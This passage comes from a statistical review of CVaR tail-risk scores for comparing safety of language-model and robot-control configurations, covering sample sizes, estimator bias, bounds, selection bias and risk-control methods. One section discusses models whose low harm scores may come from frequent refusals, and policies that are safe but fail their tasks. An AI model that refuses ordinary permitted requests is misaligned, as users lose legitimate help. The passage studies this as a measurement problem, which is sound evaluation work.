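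| Tetteh and Fleming | 3 methods, 4 locomotion tasks | 12 | 1 |
| Tetteh and Fleming | 3 methods, 4 navigation tasks | 12 | 5 |
| Tetteh and Fleming | 5 standard algorithms, 3 navigation tasks | 12 | 5 |

Many of these reversals are too small to trust. On PointButton1, for example, SAC-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian change places because their CVaRs are 245 and 242, but these values vary by more than 50 between training runs. First place changes even less often. In Hou and colleagues' data, the method with the lowest average cost also has the lowest CVaR on all five tasks, and the same model stayed first in Nitsure and colleagues' rankings of 12 older language models.

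Navigation is the exception, but only with the tasks' built-in costs. In the comparison of three methods, which used those costs, CVaR was between about three and ten times the average. Hou and colleagues also used Safety-Gymnasium navigation tasks, but they replaced the built-in costs with a small charge for each action and an occasional spike, and CVaR was at most about three times the average. How informative the tail is therefore depends on how unevenly the cost is spread across episodes, and the same kind of task can give either result.

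### What makes the two criteria disagree

The average can be split into the tail and everything else:

average = α × CVaR + (1 − α) × average of the other cases

The average and CVaR rank candidates in the same order if the cases outside the tail are equally bad for every candidate. They also agree if candidates with worse tails do worse outside the tail too, as in the language model data. They disagree when one candidate does worse in the tail but does enough better on the other cases to have the better average.

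The clearest reversal is in PointGoal2, where SAC-Lagrangian had a lower average cost than PPO-Lagrangian (55 against 90) but a higher CVaR (475 against 297). From the formula, the average cost of episodes outside the tail was about 8 for SAC and about 67 for PPO. SAC's cost was therefore usually low but occasionally very high, while PPO's was high most of the time. Even this reversal is not certain, because the difference between the CVaRs is about twice its standard error and each method had only three training runs.

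*Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) found no advantage for the tail in a different task, deciding when a language model should withhold an answer. It compared two scores based on how improbable each token (a word or part of one) was when the model wrote it. One score averages this over all tokens and the other over only the most improbable ones. Each score did better in 18 of the 36 combinations of model, subject and computing budget. The paper also proves that the two scores rank answers identically when the tokens outside the tail contribute the same fixed amount to each answer's score, which is the case of equal ordinary losses described above.

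By contrast, *CVaR-RMD* (2026) reports a benefit from selecting by the tail. A language model writes search procedures for three types of optimisation problem, and the system keeps the candidates with the best CVaR instead of the best average. This improved the tail and reduced the failure rate, while average performance remained competitive. The benefits persisted on larger problems that the system had not used for selection. Because the losses measure solution quality and not harm, the result shows that tail selection can work but gives little evidence of how often it would change a safety decision.

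The tail can also matter when it doesn't change the ranking. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (2025) measured the share of safe responses in ten areas of risk. The six best models all averaged more than 83%, but none responded safely to most of the prompts about privacy and impersonation. If each area counts as one case, CVaR at α = 0.1 is the failure rate in the worst area. For all six models, that rate is at least 50%, while the average failure rate is below 17%. Because all six share the weakness, it gives little reason to prefer one over another, but it is a good reason not to deploy any of them where privacy matters.

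### Low tail scores from doing too little

Abhishek and colleagues acknowledge that refusals and evasive answers may lower the models' harm scores, and they didn't measure how useful the answers were. Claude Sonnet 4.5's low CVaR could therefore reflect careful answers, frequent refusals or both. Readers can use the data to find the models below a CVaR limit, but not to pick the most useful of them.

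The robot studies did measure usefulness, and both include policies with safe tails that fail at their tasks. WCSAC, a method that trains on an estimate of the tail, produced several of them:

| Task | Method | CVaR | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (Tetteh and Fleming) | WCSAC | 4.5 | −683 |
| Ant | SAC-Lagrangian | 6.1 | 2,909 |
| Goal1 (Hou and colleagues) | WCSAC | 0.006 | −0.01 |
| Goal1 | CPPO | 0.053 | 17.1 |
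| Goal1 | BCPPO | 0.173 | 17.4 |

On Ant, both methods are well below the limit of 25, but choosing the one with the lower CVaR would mean accepting a return of −683 instead of 2,909. On Goal1, WCSAC has the lowest CVaR of all seven methods but achieves nothing. Both teams wrote their own versions of WCSAC, so its original authors might get better results.

Reporting return next to CVaR shows the problem but doesn't determine which method to choose. Hou and colleagues compare methods by dominance, where one method beats another if it is no worse on either measure and better on at least one. This comparison cannot eliminate the WCSAC policy on Goal1, because no other method has a CVaR as low. A developer also needs to set a minimum level of usefulness. Even a low minimum return of 5 would exclude WCSAC, and CPPO would have the lowest CVaR of the remaining methods.

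For language models, it helps to report the refusal rate and to calculate CVaR a second time over only the prompts the model answered. Suppose two models each give 20 severely harmful answers, scored 1, in a test of 1,000 prompts, and all their other outputs score 0. One model answers every prompt, while the other refuses 800. At α = 0.05, both have a CVaR of 20/50 = 0.4. Over answered prompts alone, the first model's CVaR is still 0.4, but the second's is 1, because the worst 5% of its 200 answers are all harmful. The second calculation shouldn't replace the first, since it gives no credit for refusing requests that the model could only answer harmfully. To find out whether the refusals were justified, the developer has to include harmless requests in the tests and count how many each model refuses.

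## How many tests a tail score needs

A CVaR calculated from n test results is an estimate based on only about the worst α × n of them. That was 45 of 901 prompts in the *SHARP* study and one of 20 episodes in Hou and colleagues' robot study. A tail score therefore usually needs more tests than an average does, and sometimes far more.

### The standard error

The standard error is the typical gap between an estimate and the true value. To find it for CVaR, *Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk* (Kolla, Prashanth and colleagues, 2018) splits the error of the plug-in estimate into two parts. The first is the error in the average of the overshoots (L − VaR)⁺, divided by α. The second comes from estimating VaR, and for smooth losses it becomes negligible in large samples. The squared standard error is then approximately the variance of a single overshoot divided by nα².

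The overshoot is zero in a share 1 − α of cases. In the others, its mean is m, which equals CVaR minus VaR, and its variance is v, the variance of the losses within the tail. Over all cases, its mean is αm and its mean square is α(v + m²), so its variance is α(v + m²) − α²m². Dividing by nα² gives

(standard error)² = [v + (1 − α)m²] / (nα)

The v term is the noise from averaging αn results. The m² term is there because the number of results beyond the true VaR varies between samples.

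An exponential loss with a mean of 1 gives a simple example. The logarithmic harm score −log(1 − h) has this distribution if h is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Whatever the threshold, the overshoots have mean m = 1 and variance v = 1. At α = 0.05 and n = 901, CVaR is 4.0 and its standard error is √(1.95/45) = 0.21, or 5%. The standard error of the mean is 3%. Treating the 45 tail results as an ordinary sample would give a standard error of 0.15 for CVaR, which is too small because it leaves out the m² term. The example is fairly realistic, since the intervals in the *SHARP* study imply standard errors of about 6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

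CVaR isn't always noisier than the mean. Configuration B from the section on choice rules had a loss of 100 on ten of 1,000 tests and no loss on the rest. All of its losses are in the tail, so its CVaR at α = 0.05 is its mean divided by α, and both have a standard error of 31% of their value. For B's CVaR of 20, that is 6.3. Without the earlier assumption that the results were exact, B's lead over C's 22 is too small to show that B has the lower CVaR.

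### Comparing two configurations

Suppose two configurations have roughly exponential losses, their CVaRs differ by 10% (0.4), and each is tested on its own prompts. The developer wants a test at the usual 5% significance level with 80% power, meaning that it detects a real difference four times out of five. For this, the difference has to be 2.8 times its standard error. At α = 0.05 its variance is 2 × 39/n, so each configuration needs 2.8² × 78/0.4², or about 3,800 tests. The number depends heavily on the tail share:

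| Tail share α | CVaR | Tests per configuration to detect a 10% difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the mean) | 1.0 | 1,600 |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 2,700 |
| 0.05 | 4.0 | 3,800 |
| 0.01 | 5.6 | 9,900 |
| 0.001 | 7.9 | 50,000 |

Detecting a difference of 5% takes four times as many tests as detecting one of 10%. The only two models that swapped ranks in the *SHARP* study had CVaRs 0.28 apart. Given the standard errors implied by their intervals, a study would need about 8,000 prompts to detect a true gap of that size reliably, nearly nine times as many as *SHARP* used.

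Testing both configurations on the same prompts can reduce the number of tests needed, because some of the error cancels out in the difference. If ρ is the correlation between the two configurations' overshoots on the same prompt, the number of tests is multiplied by 1 − ρ. The two tails have to share prompts for this to help, since overshoots on ordinary prompts are all zero. If the tails share half their prompts, and the severities on those prompts are otherwise unrelated, ρ is 0.23 and the developer needs about 2,900 tests instead of 3,800. If the tails contain the same prompts, ρ is 0.49 and about 2,000 tests are enough. The small gain from shared prompts in the *SHARP* study corresponds to a ρ of at most about 0.2.

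These are all numbers of independent cases. Ten outputs for the same prompt are not ten independent cases if the prompt largely determines the result. For system H, which always fails on a tenth of its prompts and never on the others, 1,000 outputs from 100 prompts provide no more information than one output from each prompt.

### Why the estimate is too low on average

The plug-in estimate is biased downward, which follows from Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula. For any fixed threshold η, the sample version of η + E[(L − η)⁺]/α is correct on average, so at the true VaR its average is the true CVaR. The plug-in estimate is the minimum of the sample version over all thresholds, so it is never above the sample version's value at the true VaR and is usually below it.

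With too few tests, the estimated CVaR can be far too low on average. Policy A has a loss of 100 in a tenth of episodes, so its true CVaR at α = 0.1 is 100. With ten episodes, the estimate is the single worst result, which is 100 if at least one episode goes wrong and 0 otherwise. At least one goes wrong 65% of the time, so the estimate averages 65. With 100 episodes, it still averages only 88. Configuration C, which has a loss of 22 in exactly 5% of cases, has a similar problem at α = 0.05. Its estimate can never exceed the true value of 22, and it averages 20.8 with 1,000 tests. The standard error formula doesn't apply to C at this tail share either, because any threshold from 0 to 22 gives the minimum in the CVaR formula.

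For smooth losses, the bias is small compared with the standard error. With an exponential loss, both can be calculated exactly:

| Tests | α | Results in the tail | Standard error | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.05 | 1 | 32% | −10% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 10 | 13% | −1.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 10 | 8% | −0.9% |
| 901 | 0.05 | 45 | 5% | −0.2% |

Rounding α × n down biases the estimate upward instead, because it averages a slightly smaller and worse tail. With 39 tests at α = 0.05, the estimate is again the single worst result, which averages 4.25, above the true 4.0. Like the upward bias from too few runs per prompt, these biases depend on the size of the test, so a developer should give all configurations the same number of prompts and runs.

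### Guarantees for a fixed number of tests

The standard error is an approximation for large samples. Concentration bounds limit the error at a stated confidence level for any number of tests, but each requires an assumption about how large losses can be.

*Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk* (Thomas and Learned-Miller, 2019) gives an upper bound on the true CVaR for losses with a known maximum b. By the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, with confidence 1 − δ, the true share of cases above any loss exceeds the share in a sample of n tests by at most √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). The bound assumes that this extra share of cases exists and that all of them have the loss b. At 95% confidence and 901 tests, the extra share is 4.1%, so these hypothetical cases make up about four fifths of a 5% tail. With fewer than 600 tests, they fill the whole tail, and the bound is b whatever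 the test results were.

The original paper claimed that the upper bound didn't depend on b. *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk Errata* (Thomas, 2020) corrected this: the bound does depend on b, but not on the minimum loss. Brown's 2007 bound requires both a minimum and a maximum and doesn't allow tied scores, but its width grows with 1/√α instead of 1/α as the tail shrinks. In Thomas and Learned-Miller's experiments, their bound was tighter than Brown's in most cases, and *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies* (2025) still calls it the state of the art.

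For pass/fail scores, a standard binomial calculation gives a much tighter bound on CVaR. Suppose 18 of 901 tests fail, so the estimated CVaR at α = 0.05 is 0.4. Thomas and Learned-Miller's bound is 1, the maximum. With the same confidence, the binomial calculation limits the true failure rate to about 3.0%, and therefore CVaR to about 0.6.

If losses have no known maximum, the developer can assume that they are light-tailed, meaning that the probability of a very large loss falls at least exponentially with its size. Under this assumption, Prashanth, Jagannathan and Kolla (2019), in *Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation*, show that the plug-in estimate misses by more than a small amount ε with probability at most

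6 exp(−c n α²ε² / (2(σ² + VaR²)))

where σ measures the spread of the losses. The constant c depends on the unknown distribution, so a developer can't turn the result into an actual interval. The theorem also assumes a continuous distribution, which rules out a judge with five grades. And it is pessimistic about small tails, because n is multiplied by α², whereas the standard error formula has nα. But it does limit errors in both directions. An earlier bound by Kolla and colleagues covers only estimates that are too high, and in a safety test the more dangerous error is an estimate that is too low.

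Prashanth and colleagues also cover heavy-tailed losses, assuming only that the average of |L|ᵖ is below a known number u for some known p above 1 and up to 2. They replace the plug-in estimate with a truncated one, which leaves out losses above a cut-off that depends on p and u. The probability of an error above ε is then at most

8 exp(−c n (αε)^(p/(p−1)))

With p = 2, halving the error takes four times as many tests, the same as for an ordinary average. With p = 1.5 it takes eight times as many, and with p = 1.2, 64 times. But p and u describe the extreme losses, which the developer knows least about.

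### Losses with infinite variance

The standard example of a heavy tail is the Pareto distribution, in which a loss exceeds t with probability t^(−a) for every t above 1. If the index a is between 1 and 2, the mean is finite but the variance is infinite, so CVaR exists but v in the standard error formula is infinite. A program that applies the formula will still report a standard error, because any actual sample has a finite variance, but the reported value will be meaningless.

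With an index of 1.5 and α = 0.05, VaR is 7.4 and CVaR is 22. A test with 901 cases has a 3% chance of including a loss large enough (about 1,000) to add another 22 to the CVaR estimate by itself. Most test sets contain no such loss, and their estimates are too low. Under standard theory for sums of such losses, the estimate is too low in about two out of three large samples.

Infinite variance is a problem for losses without a natural limit, such as money lost, records deleted or people affected, but not for harm scores from 0 to 1. A severity scale that gives disasters very high scores can cause a milder form of the problem, because the variance, though finite, may still be too large for the sample to give a reliable estimate.

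Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* that this slow convergence is unavoidable. If we know only that the average of L^(1+λ) is at most M, for some λ between 0 and 1, no method can guarantee an error that shrinks faster than n^(−λ/(1+λ)). For λ = 0.5, that rate is n^(−1/3), the same as for the truncated estimate with p = 1.5.

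They also state an upper limit on the error of the plug-in estimate, but it can't be right as stated. Suppose a loss of 400 occurs once in 8,000 cases and the loss is otherwise 0. The average of L^1.5 is then 1, and the true CVaR at α = 0.05 is also 1. According to the theorem, an estimate from 1,000 tests should be more than 6.97 too high at most 1% of the time. But at least one loss of 400 appears in 12% of test sets, and a single one, averaged over the worst 50 tests, makes the estimate 400/50 = 8, which is 7 too high. A guarantee this strong needs an estimator that limits the influence of extreme losses.

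### When resampling fails

Many evaluators use the bootstrap instead of formulas. This is the resampling method behind Abhishek and colleagues' intervals. Each resample draws n results at random from the original n, with repeats allowed. The method works when the sample's tail resembles the true tail, which requires enough tail results.

With 20 tests at α = 0.05, each resampled CVaR is one of the 20 observed losses, so the interval cannot extend above the largest of them. If losses are exponential, the largest of 20 is below the true CVaR 69% of the time. A nominal 95% interval would therefore contain the true value at most 31% of the time. More resamples don't help, because they all come from the same 20 results.

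When the variance is infinite, the bootstrap can fail even in large samples. The largest result dominates the estimate, so the resampled values depend mostly on how many times each resample includes that result. The usual fix is to draw resamples much smaller than the original sample, but the size chosen affects the answer. The bootstrap also gives intervals that are too narrow if it resamples individual outputs when only the prompts are independent. The evaluator should instead resample whole prompts, with all their outputs.

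### Choices that depend on a few results

Errors in the tail matter most when they change which configuration is chosen. Mulumudi and colleagues construct a case in which replacing a single test result reverses the choice, even though one configuration is truly better by a fixed margin. Both configurations have zero loss in slightly more than a fraction 1 − α of cases. In the rest, the better one has a heavy-tailed loss, and the worse one usually has the same loss plus a small amount. But if that heavy-tailed loss falls between n and 2n, the worse configuration's loss is much lower. One such result in the sample is enough to make the worse configuration look better.

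They show that the chance of drawing a set of n tests in which a single result determines the choice is at least a constant times n^(1−p)/(log n)², where p is the highest power of the loss with a finite average. They present this as a weakness of CVaR that choosing by the mean does not share, but in their example the mean shares it. All the losses are inside the tail, so CVaR equals the mean divided by α, and the same result would change a choice made by the mean. The example also requires the losses to change with the number of tests, so that the discount is always placed where one result can most affect the choice. The lower bound is also small. For p = 1.5 and 1,000 tests, it is 0.0007 times an unspecified constant, and it shrinks as n grows.

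The underlying concern is still reasonable, and a developer can check whether the choice changes when a few tail results are added or removed. One more loss of 100 would raise B's CVaR from 20 to 22 and tie it with C, and a second would put C ahead.

Finance offers stronger evidence of fragility. Lim, Shanthikumar and Vahn (2009), in *Fragility of CVaR in portfolio optimization*, simulated monthly returns for five assets modelled on stock indices. An imaginary investor saw only the simulated history and chose the mix with the lowest estimated CVaR for the worst 1% of months. Since the researchers knew the true distribution, they could compare the estimate with the truth. With normally distributed returns, 50 repetitions gave these ranges, in hundredths of a percent per month:

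| Months of data | Estimated CVaR of the chosen mix | Its true CVaR | True CVaR when choosing by variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 165–380 | 465–723 | 465–560 |
| 200 | 314–494 | 466–657 | 463–481 |
| 400 | 377–497 | 464–562 | 463–472 |

With 50 months of data, even the highest estimate was below the lowest true value. Estimates for randomly drawn mixes were also slightly too low, as expected from the downward bias, but choosing the lowest estimate made the gap much larger. An investor who minimised the variance instead did better on CVaR itself, because variance is easier to estimate and minimising it gives nearly the same mix when returns are normally distributed.

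The result was less one-sided when the researchers added rare, correlated losses with a Pareto-like tail. With 50 months, choosing by variance was still somewhat better, giving true CVaRs of 990 to 2,151, compared with 1,043 to 2,758 for choosing by CVaR. With 400 months, choosing by CVaR gave 988 to 1,177, compared with 980 to 1,580 for variance. The later journal article, *Conditional value‐at‐risk in portfolio optimization: Coherent but fragile* (2011), also concludes that estimation errors make the chosen portfolios unreliable.

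These simulations are a harder case for CVaR than most safety tests. The worst 1% of 50 months is half a result, and the worst 1% of 400 months is only four, compared with 45 in the *SHARP* study. The investor could also choose any mix of the five assets, which leaves more room for a lucky estimate than a choice between two finished configurations. But a developer who measures the worst 1% of 400 tests also has only four results in the tail. The advantages of CVaR described earlier, including coherence, are properties of its true value and don't reduce the error in an estimate.

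### Robust estimators and what they discard

Statisticians usually deal with this fragility by limiting how much any single result can affect the estimate. Holland and Haress (2020), in *Learning with CVaR-based feedback under potentially heavy tails*, propose an estimator that is easy to implement but requires finite variance. Mulumudi and colleagues allow infinite variance with a "truncated median-of-means" method, which divides the results into blocks, cuts off extreme values, calculates the CVaR formula in each block and takes the median across blocks before minimising over the threshold. This method also gives some protection if a minority of results are corrupted. The corruption adds an error that doesn't shrink with more tests, so running more tests won't correct for a judge that makes mistakes at a constant rate.

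These methods can discard real failures, as *DORO* can when it removes the highest losses. In the example with a loss of 400 once in 8,000 cases, the truncated estimate of Prashanth and colleagues, set for 99% confidence with p = 1.5 and u just above 1, discards every loss above about 36. Its result is therefore always 0, the same as for a configuration that never fails. The method's guarantee of a small error still holds, because 0 is closer to the true CVaR of 1 than the occasional 8 from the plug-in estimate.

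Taking a median across blocks can also hide failures that aren't especially rare. Suppose a developer divides B's 1,000 results into 25 blocks of 40. The ten losses of 100 can fall in at most ten blocks, so at least 15 blocks contain no losses and the median is 0, while the plug-in estimate is 20. With five blocks of 200 and two failures in each, the median would be 20. But the proof by Mulumudi and colleagues needs more than 140 blocks at 95% confidence, so its guarantee wouldn't apply.

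When choosing a configuration, developers should probably keep the plug-in estimate as the main score and calculate a robust estimate alongside it. If the two differ widely, the gap comes from a few results that someone can read. If those results are judge errors, the developer should correct them and recalculate. If they are real failures, the robust estimate is the wrong one to use, and the developer should spend the money on more tests of the kind that produced them.

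## Choosing among many configurations with limited tests

A developer who compares two configurations has to check whether the difference between their scores is noise. With twenty configurations, the lowest score is also likely to understate the risk, because a configuration is more likely to get the lowest score if errors make it look safer than it is. The developer must also divide a limited number of tests among all twenty.

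### Why the winner's score is too low

Suppose 20 configurations all have a true CVaR of 4.0 at α = 0.05, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard error of 0.21, about what 901 tests give for an exponential loss. The lowest of 20 such errors averages 1.87 standard errors below zero, so the winner looks about 0.39 better than it is. The bias grows with the number of candidates:

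| Equally good candidates | Average estimate of the winner | Selection bias |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.88 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 3.76 | 0.24 |
| 20 | 3.61 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 3.47 | 0.53 |
| 1,000 | 3.32 | 0.68 |

The plug-in estimate's downward bias is only about 0.01 here, so nearly all of the error comes from selecting the winner. An ordinary 95% interval around the winner's score misses the true value about 40% of the time. If the developer requires a CVaR of at most 3.8, all 20 configurations should fail, but at least one estimate falls under the limit 98% of the time.

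The bias is smaller when one configuration is so much better than the rest that it would win despite almost any errors. It is also smaller when all configurations answer the same prompts, since an error they share doesn't affect which one wins. With a correlation of 0.2 between the errors, the bias falls from 0.39 to 0.35. Candidates also include versions the developer tried and dropped. Someone who rewrites a system prompt fifty times and checks each version on the same tests has chosen among fifty configurations, even if only the last one appears in the report.

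### Fresh tests for the winner

The simplest remedy is to run the winner on new tests and report only that result. The errors that helped it win don't affect the new score, so the selection bias disappears.

Retesting the winner on new cases takes little extra work if those cases are easy to make, because only one configuration is retested. With 10,000 test calls and 20 candidates, a developer could run 500 tests on each. Reserving 1,000 calls for the winner leaves 450 tests per candidate and raises the standard error in the selection stage only from 0.28 to 0.29. With 1,000 new tests, 50 of the winner's results fall in the tail, and the standard error is 0.20.

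Setting test cases aside is a bigger drawback when they are scarce. A developer with 901 prompts who sets half of them aside has about 22 tail results per configuration for selection instead of 45, and the standard error rises from 0.21 to 0.29. If the winner then does badly on the second half and the developer tries the runner-up and then the third-place configuration on the same prompts, the bias starts to come back.

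Fresh tests correct the reported score, but they don't improve the choice. Suppose one of the 20 configurations has a CVaR of 3.6 and the others have 4.0. With 500 tests each, the best one has the lowest estimate only a little more than a third of the time.

### An upper bound for every candidate

A developer can instead calculate a cautious upper bound for each configuration and reject those whose bound is too high. *Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill and colleagues, 2024) applies this method to choosing a system prompt, the standing instruction that a language model receives before the user's question.

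The developer supplies the candidate prompts, a set of test questions, a way to score losses, a risk measure such as CVaR, a limit on it and a confidence level. The procedure then has three steps:

1. Run the model with every prompt on every test question and score the outputs.
2. For each prompt, calculate an upper bound on VaR at all tail shares at once. Averaging these bounds over the tail gives an upper bound on CVaR, because CVaR is the average of VaR over the tail.
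3. Keep the prompts whose bound is within the limit.

The result is a list of prompts that all meet the limit, with the stated confidence. The developer can use the same test results to pick the most helpful prompt on the list, because the guarantee covers the whole list. But the chosen prompt's measured helpfulness is subject to selection bias, just as a CVaR would be.

Each bound must be stricter for the guarantee to cover many prompts together. The Bonferroni correction, which Zollo and colleagues recommend for multiple tests, divides the permitted error probability by the number of tests. With 20 prompts and 95% confidence overall, each bound needs 99.75% confidence. If the developer uses the standard error formula, the margin above each estimate grows from 1.64 to 2.81 standard errors.

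Choosing among many configurations loosens bounds more when they assume nothing about the shape of the losses. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and a prompt scores 0 on all 500 of its tests. At 99.75% confidence, its true failure rate could still be 1.2%, so no valid bound on its CVaR at α = 0.05 can be below 0.24. For a single prompt at 95% confidence, that limit is 0.12. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov bound, one of the methods in the paper, would need about 1,200 tests per prompt to give any information about a 5% tail. The Berk–Jones bound, another of the paper's methods, is tighter in the tail.

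The main experiment used 20 prompts for Flan-T5-XXL, a model that is now very old, and 3,500 questions from a public dataset of conversations with assistants. Separate automatic scorers rated toxicity and helpfulness. The toxicity score had to be at most 0.05 for 92.5% of outputs, with 95% confidence. The most helpful prompt broke this limit on held-out questions, while the most helpful prompt on the approved list met it.

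This was a limit on VaR, not CVaR, so it didn't restrict the worst 7.5% of outputs. A prompt that produced maximally toxic answers 5% of the time could have passed. The method can bound CVaR in the same way, but the experiment doesn't show how many prompts would meet a CVaR limit.

The guarantee also requires the test questions to come from the same distribution as real ones. Zollo and colleagues tried to relax this requirement for developers who have scored examples from one source but only unscored questions from another. Their method keeps scored examples in proportions that match the new questions, then widens the bound to allow for errors in the matching. They tested it on the median toxicity of a single prompt, moving from ordinary questions to hostile ones. The uncorrected bound failed because it was 0.00078, slightly below the true median of 0.00083. The corrected bound held, but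 at 0.01541 it was almost 19 times the true value. A median is far easier to bound than a tail, and this experiment had about 40,000 examples from each source.

Sometimes no prompt passes. Zollo and colleagues count this as a limitation, but for a safety decision it is a useful result.

### A filter calibrated to human ratings

Chen and colleagues choose a filter's threshold instead of a prompt. Their method, conformal tail risk control, filters answers by cheap machine scores while limiting the CVaR of human-rated harm. The developer needs a set of prompts, several answers to each, a machine score and a human rating for every answer, a CVaR limit and a confidence level.

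The filter keeps answers whose machine score is below a threshold. A prompt's loss is the worst human rating among the answers kept, or 0 if the filter keeps none. The procedure starts at the strictest threshold and gradually loosens it. At each step it adds a safety margin to the CVaR of these losses, and it stops just before the total exceeds the limit. After deployment, the system generates answers until one scores below the threshold, or declines to answer.

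Although the procedure may try hundreds of thresholds, it needs no Bonferroni correction. Loosening the filter can only add answers, so the true CVaR never falls as the threshold rises. To choose a threshold that is too loose, the procedure must first accept the one at which the true CVaR reaches the limit, which happens only if the bound at that threshold is wrong. Twenty system prompts have no such order, so an error in the bound for any of them can cause a bad choice.

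The guarantee requires the human ratings to be accurate and future prompts to resemble those in the tests. It holds even if the machine scores are inaccurate, but poor scores make the filter reject more harmless answers, so generating an acceptable one takes more computation.

Chen and colleagues compare three safety margins. They prefer the one based on the standard error, and its guarantee is exact only in the limit of many prompts, although they promise finite-sample guarantees in the introduction. The theorem behind it also assumes no tied losses, but all refusals tie at 0. This should matter little if refusals stay outside the tail. The other two margins hold for any number of prompts, but they are wider because they cover every possible weighting of the quantiles at once.

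In the experiments, Llama 2 7B gave 40 answers to each of 10,000 prompts known to provoke toxic text, and a filter for quality and variety kept at most 32 per prompt. The researchers used 60% of the prompts to set the threshold and the rest to check it, with tail shares of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1. All three versions kept CVaR within the limits. The version based on the standard error came closest to the limits, so it rejected the fewest answers, and its advantage grew as the tail share shrank.

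However, the "human" ratings came from Detoxify, an automatic toxicity classifier, and the machine scores came from a deliberately biased copy of it. The experiment therefore shows that the calibration works when one classifier replaces people, but not how well it works with inconsistent human raters. Real ratings would also be expensive, since 6,000 prompts with up to 32 answers each would require up to 192,000 ratings. The smallest tail share tested was 10%, twice the 5% that many safety comparisons use.

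### More tests for the closest candidates

Giving every configuration the same number of tests wastes many on candidates that are clearly bad. Statisticians study how to divide the tests better as a multi-armed bandit problem. Prashanth and colleagues adapted an existing method, successive rejects, to find the candidate with the lowest CVaR within a fixed number of tests.

With K candidates there are K − 1 rounds. In each round, the developer tests all remaining candidates equally, recalculates their CVaRs from all results so far and removes the one with the highest. By the end of round k, each remaining candidate has had

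(n − K) / (S × (K + 1 − k))

tests, rounded up, where n is the total budget and S is 1/2 plus the sum of 1/2, 1/3 and so on up to 1/K. For 20 candidates, S is about 3.1. With a budget of 10,000 tests and α = 0.05:

| Round | Candidates at the start | Tests each by the end | Results in the tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 162 | 8 |
| 10 | 11 | 293 | 15 |
| 16 | 5 | 645 | 32 |
| 19 | 2 | 1,611 | 81 |

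The two finalists get more than three times as many tests as under equal division. If their true CVaRs are 3.6 and 4.0, the gap is 1.9 times the standard error of the difference, compared with 1.1 times if each had 500 tests.

The drawback is a higher risk of an early mistake. In the first round, the tail contains only eight results, so a single loss of 100 adds about 12 to a configuration's CVaR. One unlucky result can permanently eliminate a configuration that fails less often than the others. When most failures are rare and severe, it makes sense to test every configuration more before the first elimination.

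Prashanth and colleagues prove that the probability of choosing the wrong candidate is at most

4K(K − 1) exp(−α(n − K)G / (H × S))

for light-tailed, continuous losses. G depends on the unknown loss distributions, and H measures how hard the candidates are to tell apart. If Δᵢ is the gap between the CVaR of the i-th best candidate and that of the best, H is the largest value of i / min(Δᵢ/2, Δᵢ²/4) among the candidates other than the best.

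H depends more on how many configurations are close to the best one than on the total number of candidates. When one configuration has a CVaR of 3.6 and nineteen have 4.0, every gap is 0.4 and H is 20/0.04 = 500. If only one of the nineteen is that close and the others are at least 2 worse than the best, H falls to 50, and a tenth of the tests gives about the same bound. Halving the gap from 0.4 to 0.2 quadruples H.

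The bound is far too loose to serve as a guarantee. For roughly exponential losses and nineteen rivals with a gap of 0.4, it stays above 1, and is therefore uninformative, until the budget exceeds 800,000 tests. The proof in the 2019 version supports a somewhat weaker result than the theorem states, with 8K(K − 1) in front and G as the smallest of the candidates' constants, where the theorem uses the largest. That version also includes no experiments, so the case for the method depends on how it allocates tests, not on a measured success rate.

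*Statistically Robust, Risk-Averse Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2020) studies the same problem for a weighted sum of the mean and CVaR. It assumes only that some moment of the loss is bounded, so it also covers heavy-tailed losses. It derives limits on how well any robust algorithm can do with a fixed budget of tests, and proposes two classes of algorithm that come close to those limits when the budget is large.

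### Searching over continuous settings

A refusal threshold or a sampling temperature can take any value in a range, and several such settings together allow far more combinations than anyone could test. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to decide what to test next. The usual model, a Gaussian process, predicts the loss at untested settings from the results at nearby ones and estimates how uncertain each prediction is.

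For CVaR, the model covers both the setting and the test conditions, such as the kind of request. The algorithm picks a setting and a condition together, so the developer doesn't have to draw conditions at random, but does have to know how common each one is. Cakmak and colleagues proposed a method for CVaR and other risk measures in 2020. Nguyen and colleagues proposed two algorithms for CVaR, CV-UCB and CV-TS, in 2021. In *Bayesian Optimization of CVaR with Unknown Hyperparameters*, Margraf, Hanselle and colleagues (2026) credit these as the first algorithms with a proof that their average shortfall in CVaR, compared with the best setting, shrinks towards zero.

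CV-UCB calculates a lower and an upper limit on the CVaR of every setting. Suppose the limits are 2 and 6 for setting X, 3 and 4 for Y, and 5 and 9 for Z. The algorithm tests X next because X might be the best, even though Y is the safer choice on present evidence. If X does badly, its lower limit rises and the algorithm tests Y. It doesn't test Z, which is worse than Y even at its best.

After picking X, the algorithm tests it in the condition where the model's prediction is least certain. This is enough to control the error in CVaR. Because CVaR is monotone and translation invariant, if the two limits on the loss differ by at most g in every condition, the resulting limits on CVaR also differ by at most g.

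The recommended configuration depends on the Gaussian process's length scale, which determines how quickly the model's predictions can change between neighbouring conditions. If the length scale is too long, the model smooths over a narrow region of severe losses. Margraf and colleagues show this with an artificial function with a sharp ridge of high loss in a small range of conditions. A model with a length scale of 0.04 finds the ridge, but one with a length scale of 3.0 misses it and recommends a setting that is nearly the worst available.

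The usual way to choose a length scale makes this worse. It picks the length scale that makes the observed results most probable. Most results come from ordinary conditions, so a length scale that predicts those well is chosen even if it predicts the tail poorly. For a language model, the ridge might be one kind of medical question that the model handles very badly at permissive settings.

The paper's own method, HE-CV-UCB, starts with a finite set of models, at least one of which has to be correct. Each step goes as follows:

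1. Find the setting with the lowest lower limit on CVaR according to any remaining model, and note which model gave it.
2. Find the remaining model that is most pessimistic about that setting.
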